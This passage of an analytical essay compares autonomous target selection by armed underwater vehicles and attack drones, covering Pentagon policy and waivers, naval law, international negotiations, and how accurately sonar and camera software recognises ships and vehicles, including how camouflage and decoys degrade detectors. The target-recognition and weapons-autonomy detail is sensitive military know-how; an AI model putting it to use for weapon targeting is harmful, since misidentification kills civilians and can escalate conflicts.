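| UUV sent against one ship at sea | one ship, days before the attack | semi-autonomous only if it can recognise that ship | only if it cannot |
| UUV told to attack any submarine | area, time and type of target | autonomous | yes, twice |
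| Hammerhead mine | area, time and type of target | outside the directive | no |

The directive does not define a mine, which leaves some room to argue about what counts as one. The US Navy has had a mine that travels to its place on the seabed after a submarine launches it from a distance. An official could call a UUV another mobile mine if it settled on the bottom and waited, but that would be much harder to defend if the UUV then moved on to look for ships.

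### What naval law requires

The directive is an internal order, and a UUV that hunts submarines must also comply with the law of war. Besides its one-hour limit on free-floating mines, the 1907 Hague convention on contact mines requires moored mines to become harmless if they break loose and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. It also requires navies to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and, once they stop watching a minefield, to announce the danger as soon as military needs allow.

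The convention applies only to the torpedo a hunting UUV fires, because the UUV itself is not a contact mine. It is binding only if every country in the war is a party, and Russia never joined. The only mines it names are contact mines, although naval lawyers generally apply its principles to influence mines too. Still, it shows that governments in 1907 were willing to accept weapons that sink ships nobody has chosen, if navies limited the danger and gave warning.

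The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at what they may lawfully attack. A neutral submarine is not normally a lawful target, even though it is a warship. An order to attack "any submarine" would therefore be lawful only if commanders had good reason to think that all the submarines present were hostile.

The duty of precaution is harder to meet when planners are out of contact with a UUV. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of naval law by lawyers and naval officers, people who plan an attack must take all feasible measures to find out what else is in the area, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that civilian losses would be excessive. Without contact, they can do neither at the time of the attack, so they would have to build the precautions into the UUV's orders, for example by limiting it to a small area of deep water and setting an early expiry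 date.

### Can a UUV be a warship?

Naval law traditionally reserves the right to attack at sea for warships and military aircraft. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which the US Naval War College published in 2023, keeps this rule. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship belongs to a country's armed forces, carries outward marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command, and has a crew under military discipline. A UUV has no crew aboard, so lawyers disagree about whether it can qualify as a warship.

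The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook for commanders allows the Navy to designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it, remotely or by other means. The argument is that the legal definition of a warship exists to make a state answerable for its ships, and an officer ashore can serve that purpose. One objection is that an uncrewed underwater vehicle that has been out of contact for a week has no crew, even a remote one.

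Other lawyers treat the UUV as equipment of the warship that launched it, like a torpedo. The right to attack then belongs to that ship and its captain. This view is reasonable for a small UUV that leaves a submarine's torpedo tube and returns the same day, but less convincing for an XLUUV that leaves a pier by itself and stays away for a month.

A UUV's legal status also affects what other navies may do to it. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. The United States demanded its return, calling it a "sovereign immune" vessel, which no other state may seize. China called it an unidentified device and returned it five days later.

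The dispute will probably not stop a navy at war from attacking with uncrewed vessels, since Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats that raise the same legal doubt. Laying mines is also an act of war, so a navy that decides Orca may lawfully lay them has already accepted most of the argument for letting it fire a torpedo.

### Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But that involvement can mean setting the weapon's limits in advance, so a UUV that chose targets within a defined area might be acceptable. It is therefore hard to tell from the policy what would follow from the Excalibur trial.

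Ukraine has no known equivalent of the American directive, only its official position that it fields no weapons that choose their own targets. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a binding international agreement in November 2026, months after Fedorov described the tests in Crimea. Support for an agreement is compatible with the tests, since a country can want a rule that would also bind Russia and still test weapons until one exists.

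Russia has told the UN talks that people should keep control of weapons, but that each state should decide how. Its working papers define a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed "technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without an operator. Russia could argue that a Molniya, which destroys itself when it hits a target, is ordnance and so falls outside the definition.

China's definition, from a 2018 position paper, is narrower still. It lists five features: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any stage of the task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it is indiscriminate, and it can learn and extend its own functions. Hardly any weapon a navy would want has all five. A UUV that searched for ships and chose which to sink would not meet the definition if its operators could cancel the attack by low-frequency radio. Neither Russia nor China has published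 anything comparable to the American approval procedure.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

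The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. In an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed negotiations, but a vote there does not create binding law.

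The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. This would probably affect drones more than UUVs. Drones that hunt soldiers would be illegal, but a UUV that hunts submarines might not be, because it targets a vessel, even though there are people inside. It might still be illegal if it roamed so widely that nobody could predict what it would attack. Governments might also leave naval weapons out of any agreement, since the convention's protocol on mines does not cover anti-ship mines at sea.

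### Waivers and the pressure of war

The armies with the strongest reasons to let drones search for targets have the fewest published rules. Directive 3000.09 does not bind Ukraine or Russia, and Human Rights Watch points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The American and British navies, which are testing armed UUVs, do have written policies. On paper, rules should slow delegation more at sea than over Ukraine.

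There is little evidence of how well the American review works. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Horowitz thinks myths about the directive have discouraged the armed services from developing autonomous weapons. If he is right, the mistaken belief that the directive bans these weapons may have restrained the services more than the review has.

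Horowitz stresses that the directive does not limit research, prototyping or experimentation, so the US Navy would not need a senior official's approval before testing a UUV that chose its own target.

Horowitz says the war in Ukraine was one reason for the 2023 rewrite of American policy, because jamming there had shown the need for weapons that do not depend on a pilot. He also considers autonomous weapons increasingly critical for a war in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may not have reliable communications.

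The targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further, saying that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The reasons it gives are the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI, not lost links. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, but the directive would not prevent a change.

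To get autonomous systems into service sooner, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials on 30 September 2026 to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and to develop a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose, and the dispute went to court.

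In a war, the deputy secretary of defense could also waive the Pentagon's senior review for "urgent military need". As Scharre reads the 2012 wording, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but the 2023 version lets any one of four officials request one. One official's request and the deputy secretary's approval could therefore exempt a submarine-hunting UUV from the senior review. Under the 2012 version, a waiver also explicitly could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits this, although the armed services still have a separate duty to review the legality of their weapons.

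## Recognising a target by sonar and by camera, and the cost of a mistake

Two weapons that are out of contact for equally long may not deserve the same trust. A weapon that chooses its own target must be able to recognise it, and its owner must be able to bear the consequences of a mistake.

A submerged UUV has to recognise targets mostly by listening. Cameras work badly in deep or murky water, as Vishwakarma and colleagues point out, and sonar that sends out pulses gives a sparse and ambiguous picture. The pulses also reveal the UUV to everyone nearby. An attack drone has a camera, and air is much clearer than water.

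### Telling ships apart by their noise

Passive sonar listens for sound without emitting any. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), a paper on recognising vessels by sound, divides a ship's noise into steady tones from the engines and propeller, a broad hiss, and a regular rise and fall in the loudness of some of that hiss, caused by the turning propeller blades.

A five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces tones at 2 Hz and its multiples, including a blade tone at 10 Hz. Software can also find this rhythm by measuring how the loudness of the propeller's hiss rises and falls, a method called DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise). But a four-bladed propeller turning 2.5 times a second also has a blade tone at 10 Hz, so the software may need the other tones to tell the two apart. In real recordings the rhythm is often weak and ambient noise obscures it, according to *Bio-inspired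 efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* (2026).

The same ship can also sound different from one day to the next. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) compares recordings of one passenger ship, the Minho Uno, at different ranges, water depths and wind speeds. The high frequencies fade as the range and depth increase. Movement also has a small effect, since an approach at 15 knots raises all of a ship's tones by about 0.5 percent.

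*Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik, 2025) describes a neural network that splits sound into 96 frequency bands. About 60 of the bands helped to distinguish a tug from background noise when the ships were within 2 km, but only the lowest ten or so were reliable when the recordings included ships up to 4 km away. An earlier model's accuracy had dropped from about 94 to 84 percent when the recordings came from a mix of distances, while the new network reached 96.6 percent.

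### Ships the software has never heard

That 96.6 percent is probably too high. The network's recordings came from VTUAD, a public collection made near Vancouver, and *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) found that VTUAD's standard split into training and test data appears to be random. One second of a ship's noise may be in the training data and the next second in the test data, so a network can score well by recognising a ship from its training data.

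Hashemi and colleagues re-split three collections so that no ship appeared in both the training and the test data. The table shows the results for one type of network.

| Collection | Ships | Accuracy with a random division | Accuracy on new ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 265 | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD (ships within 4 km) | 93 | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip (balanced subset) | 3,175 | 83% | 67% |

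The network only had to sort sounds into tugs, tankers, cargo ships and passenger ships, with background noise as a fifth category in VTUAD and UniqueShip. Random guessing among five categories would score 20 percent, so 42 percent is poor.

Doubling the number of different ships added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound from the same ships added roughly 1. If each doubling of ships kept adding the same amount, going from 67 to 95 percent would take about 11 doublings, or more than 6 million ships. Better methods therefore matter more than collecting more recordings.

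One promising method adapts a network trained on human speech to recognise ships. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this using DeepShip, then tested the network on passenger ships recorded off Spain. Standard networks identified 53 to 70 percent of these correctly. The speech-based network identified 80 percent of five-second clips and 97 percent of full recordings (29 out of 30). Listening for longer seems to help a great deal, and a UUV usually has more time to listen than a drone has to look. But all 30 recordings were of passenger ships, so the test could not show how often the network would mistake something else for the class it is looking for, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake for a weapon.

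Very high scores on the Spanish collection, ShipsEar, deserve particular caution. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) scored 0.99 out of 1 on it in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, but warned that they could not trace which clips came from the same recording, so they could not verify that the result would hold for new recordings.

These studies are also mostly about merchant ships, which broadcast their identity by radio, so researchers can use the broadcasts to label the recordings. A submerged submarine broadcasts nothing, and its crew tries to be quiet. *UA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models that interpret underwater sound, uses simulated noise for naval vessels and underwater vehicles. In the simulation, naval vessels and cargo ships both have three, four or five propeller blades, so a model cannot tell them apart by blade count alone.

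Navies have their own secret recordings, better sonar than a single hydrophone, and probably better results. Their recordings may be especially useful for recognising a particular ship. The large gap between the two accuracy columns suggests that software recognises a previously recorded ship more easily than a new ship of a familiar type, though some of the gap may come from background noise shared by clips of the same ship. A navy that has recorded an enemy frigate several times might therefore be able to send a UUV to attack it, even if the UUV could not be trusted with an order to attack frigates in general.

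### What a drone's camera has to work with

A camera gives recognition software shapes as well as textures, but often very few pixels. Suppose an FPV camera has a 90-degree view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide. At 500 metres the picture spans 1,000 metres, so a tank 7 metres long is only 9 pixels across. At 100 metres it is about 45. This helps explain why one Ukrainian manufacturer complained that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

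The software passes the image through layers of filters. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to combinations such as a turret above a pair of tracks. The software then scores each part of the image for each kind of object it was trained to recognise, and reports an object if the score is high enough. It may also learn shortcuts. If most of the tanks in its training pictures stand on bare mud, for example, the presence of mud may raise the score for a tank.

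Recognition is harder in places a detector was not trained on. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four detectors to find cars in aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, then tested them on photographs of Utah. The detectors scored between 53 and 63 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding the cars and penalises false detections. The cars were about 36 pixels long, so lack of detail was probably not the main problem.

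The researchers then trained the detectors on artificial pictures that looked like Utah, and the scores rose to between 69 and 75. To generate the pictures, they needed real photographs of Utah, but only had to mark whether each one contained a car. An army could do something similar with reconnaissance footage of the area it plans to attack. General-purpose detectors, which look for whatever a user describes in words, scored below 18, so a drone maker cannot simply install one and expect it to work from the air.

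### Camouflage and decoys

In war, the enemy also camouflages targets. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 24 photographs of each of 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on photographs of vehicles with and without camouflage. Its score for finding each vehicle, outlining it and naming its type fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. The score was 54.1 with branches and leaves and 60.4 with netting.

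Stein and colleagues used image-editing AI to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9 and recovered less than half of the loss. Even drawing black bars across the vehicles raised the score to 62.6, apparently because the detector learned to recognise vehicles that were only partly visible.

These were close-up photographs from the ground, in which the vehicles were usually still easy to see. The detector had most trouble telling similar types apart. The types in the test included the Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and the T-90, which Russia uses, so a drone over Ukraine that confused them could make a deadly mistake. Camouflage probably works differently from the air, where it may hide a small, distant vehicle completely.

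Decoys, by contrast, make a worthless object look like a target. An army can put out inflatable tanks, and a ship or submarine can release a device that plays engine noise. The maker can design the decoy around the features that the software uses. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe how deliberately altered data can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence, and they knew of no complete remedy. The plastic sheeting around Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks is a crude attempt at the same thing.

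A decoy does much less harm to an army with cheap drones than to a navy with a few UUVs. If there are nine decoys for each real gun and the software cannot tell them apart, an army needs on average ten hits for each gun it destroys. At $350 per drone, that is $3,500 plus the cost of drones that miss, which is very little for destroying a gun. A UUV with one torpedo that fires at a decoy has no weapon left and has revealed its presence.

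### When most alarms are false

How often a weapon would attack the wrong thing depends on both its accuracy and how many of the objects it encounters are targets.

Take an illustrative machine that flags 95 percent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1 percent of all others. If a fraction p of the contacts are hostile, the chance that a flagged contact really is hostile is

0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

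The table works this out for 100,000 contacts.

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Hostile contacts flagged | Other contacts flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 9 in 10 | 85,500 | 100 | 99.9% |

The top row roughly describes a UUV hunting a warship in a busy strait. If it attacked whenever the software raised an alarm, more than nine out of ten attacks would be on the wrong ship, even though the software correctly classifies 99 percent of neutral vessels. The bottom row is more like a stretch of the front that civilians have left, where almost every vehicle on the far side belongs to the enemy. On these numbers, equally accurate recognition could be acceptable in a drone but disastrous in a UUV.

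But a navy can reverse the comparison by declaring an exclusion zone and warning ships to stay out. If one contact in 1,000 is hostile and the warning drives away 99 percent of the others, the chance that an alarm is right rises from 8.7 percent to about 90 percent. The remaining ships may be neutral, and the duty of distinction still protects them.

Clearing ships out of an area does not remove other sources of sound. In 1982 Britain declared an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands. British forces attacked many false sonar contacts during the war, some of them probably whales, and never hit the San Luis, the Argentine submarine that was hunting their ships. Hunting submarines in deep water endangers fewer civilians than hunting surface ships, but the share of sonar contacts that are real targets can still be very low.

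On land, the military lorries that a drone looks for far behind the front may share the road with buses, ambulances and farmers. If one vehicle in a hundred is military, about half the alarms are false. The proportion of military vehicles can also change within hours, for example when people start to leave a town under attack.

The software's designers could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before it raises an alarm, but the reduction would have to be very large. In the busy strait, the software could wrongly flag only about one neutral contact in 104,000 if 99 percent of its alarms were to be right and it still had to flag 95 percent of hostile ships. To be 95 percent confident that it met this standard, testers would need to test it on more than 300,000 independent neutral contacts without a false alarm, and UniqueShip contains only 4,218 ships.

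Published sonar software falls far short of that standard. The network built by Elsborg and colleagues mistook 2.2 percent of background clips for tugs, compared with 14 percent for the earlier model, but neither test excluded ships from the training data. A UUV can improve its chances of identifying a target correctly by listening for longer, comparing several kinds of signal or raising a camera above the surface, although the camera would expose it.

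### Learning from thousands of attacks, or from very few

Ukraine reported 11,000 drone sorties a day for March 2026. If each produced five minutes of usable video, the total would be over 900 hours a day. UniqueShip contains 2,460 hours of ship noise, recorded between 2016 and 2023. At that rate, Ukrainian drones would produce as many hours of video in less than three days.

In *ONCship* (2026), Cao, Zhang and Zhang assembled another collection of ship noise, with 4,521 hours from six seabed recording stations. The older DeepShip collection has 47 hours and ShipsEar just over 3, according to *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025). Larger collections have not yet solved the problem of recognising ships by sound. Cao and colleagues trained a network on their recordings and a large collection of general sounds, then fitted a simple classifier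 to it, and the result scored 62 percent on DeepShip.

Military pictures are also scarce outside the armies that are fighting. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that developers often have only small and sensitive data sets, and that public sources offer little variety. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, says that large and representative military collections are often too expensive or infeasible to build. Access to footage from the front therefore gives a drone company a big advantage.

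People still have to label the footage, and jamming may spoil its last few seconds. The footage is also biased towards what pilots chose to attack. If a network were trained only on strike videos, its training data would include thousands of military lorries but few of the civilian vans that pilots looked at and left alone. Those vans are the most important examples for teaching it to avoid killing civilians. Engineers could fix this by keeping video from searches as well as strikes.

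The greatest advantage for drones is probably that their makers can correct mistakes quickly. If a drone hits a decoy, another drone may film the result, and the maker can add the pictures to its training data and load new software onto the next batch. The enemy learns quickly too, so a detector that worked last month may fail against new netting.

Navies have very few attacks to learn from, because CAPTOR never matched a signature in combat and the Excalibur trial had no announced target. An exercise needs a safe stretch of sea, boats to recover the equipment, and preferably a real submarine as the target.

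Navies can, however, test recognition without firing anything. A UUV could follow ships for months and record what it would have attacked, and people could then compare its choices with what a crewed submarine or aircraft had observed. If the US Navy or another navy has done this on a large scale, it may know much more about how reliable its software is than published research suggests. But it would probably keep the results secret, so outsiders and even allies would have trouble checking them. Peacetime recordings may also be a poor guide to how an enemy submarine sounds in war, when its captain has good reason to go slowly and switch off machinery.

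### What an error costs, and what a lost weapon costs

An FPV drone can cost as little as $350, so an army expects to lose it. GAO's figures for Orca's cost overrun imply a total of about $620 million for the five vehicles the Navy ordered, or about $124 million each, including development. That would buy about 350,000 FPV drones at $350 each. Smaller UUVs cost far less, and Furgolle reports that commercial components have become much cheaper, but he still expects cost, maintenance and a need for skilled people to limit how many UUVs navies can use.

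An enemy that captured a UUV carrying a library of submarine sounds could also learn which of its own boats the navy had recorded and which features the software used to recognise them. It might then defeat every other UUV with the same library by quietening those features or copying them in a decoy.

The cost of attacking the wrong target differs even more. One way to think about it is that a commander should allow an attack only if the chance that the target is correct is greater than

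C ÷ (V + C)

where V is the value of hitting the right target and C is the harm from hitting the wrong one, including the wasted weapon. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the chance only has to exceed 50 percent. If it is 100 times as bad, the chance has to exceed 99 percent. Nobody can put exact numbers on these harms, but the formula shows why an army might accept a doubtful attack on a possible decoy and a navy might refuse one on a possible ferry.

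A drone that attacks the wrong target usually kills fewer people than a torpedo that does, but that alone does not make drones safer, because many more of them are used. Ukraine uses over 200,000 a month. If software chose all their targets and 1 percent attacked the wrong object, that would be over 2,000 errors a month. Many would hit wrecks or decoys, but some would kill civilians or Ukrainian soldiers.

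A single mistaken attack at sea can cause an international crisis. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a U-boat captain torpedoed the liner Athenia, apparently believing it was an armed merchant cruiser. More than 100 people died, some of them Americans, and the German government denied responsibility. The captain had seen the ship himself, so keeping a person in control does not prevent such mistakes. But his government could question him when he came home. A navy whose UUV sank a neutral liner would have to explain the attack from whatever the vehicle's computer had recorded.

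Hitting a friendly submarine could kill a hundred or more people and destroy a vessel that takes years to replace. Hitting any submarine that carries nuclear missiles could be much worse, because its government depends on it to retaliate after a nuclear attack and might see the sinking as the start of an attempt to disarm the country. Horowitz and colleagues warn that conventional autonomous systems that follow or attack such submarines could affect nuclear stability.

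Escalation can be accidental, when a state does something it did not intend, or inadvertent, when it acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed another state's red line. An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) with orders to attack any submarine could cause either. It might sink a neutral or nuclear-armed boat because its software misidentified the sound. Or it might correctly identify an enemy submarine and sink it as ordered, and its owners might learn only afterwards that the submarine had nuclear missiles aboard. Better recognition would help prevent inadvertent escalation only if the UUV could tell missile submarines from the enemy's other boats and had orders not to attack the missile submarines.

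Horowitz and colleagues also point out that there is no known case of an accidental war, and that nuclear powers have spent heavily on preventing one. But they expect states to be more willing to accept risky kinds of autonomy if they fear losing their ability to retaliate.

A faulty weapon also stays dangerous longer at sea. Nobody can recall an FPV drone that has lost its link, but its flight usually ends within seconds or minutes. If an army discovers a fault in its target-choice software, it can stop launching drones the same day, though it may already have launched thousands. A navy with ten UUVs on patrol can only broadcast a cancellation, which they may not receive.
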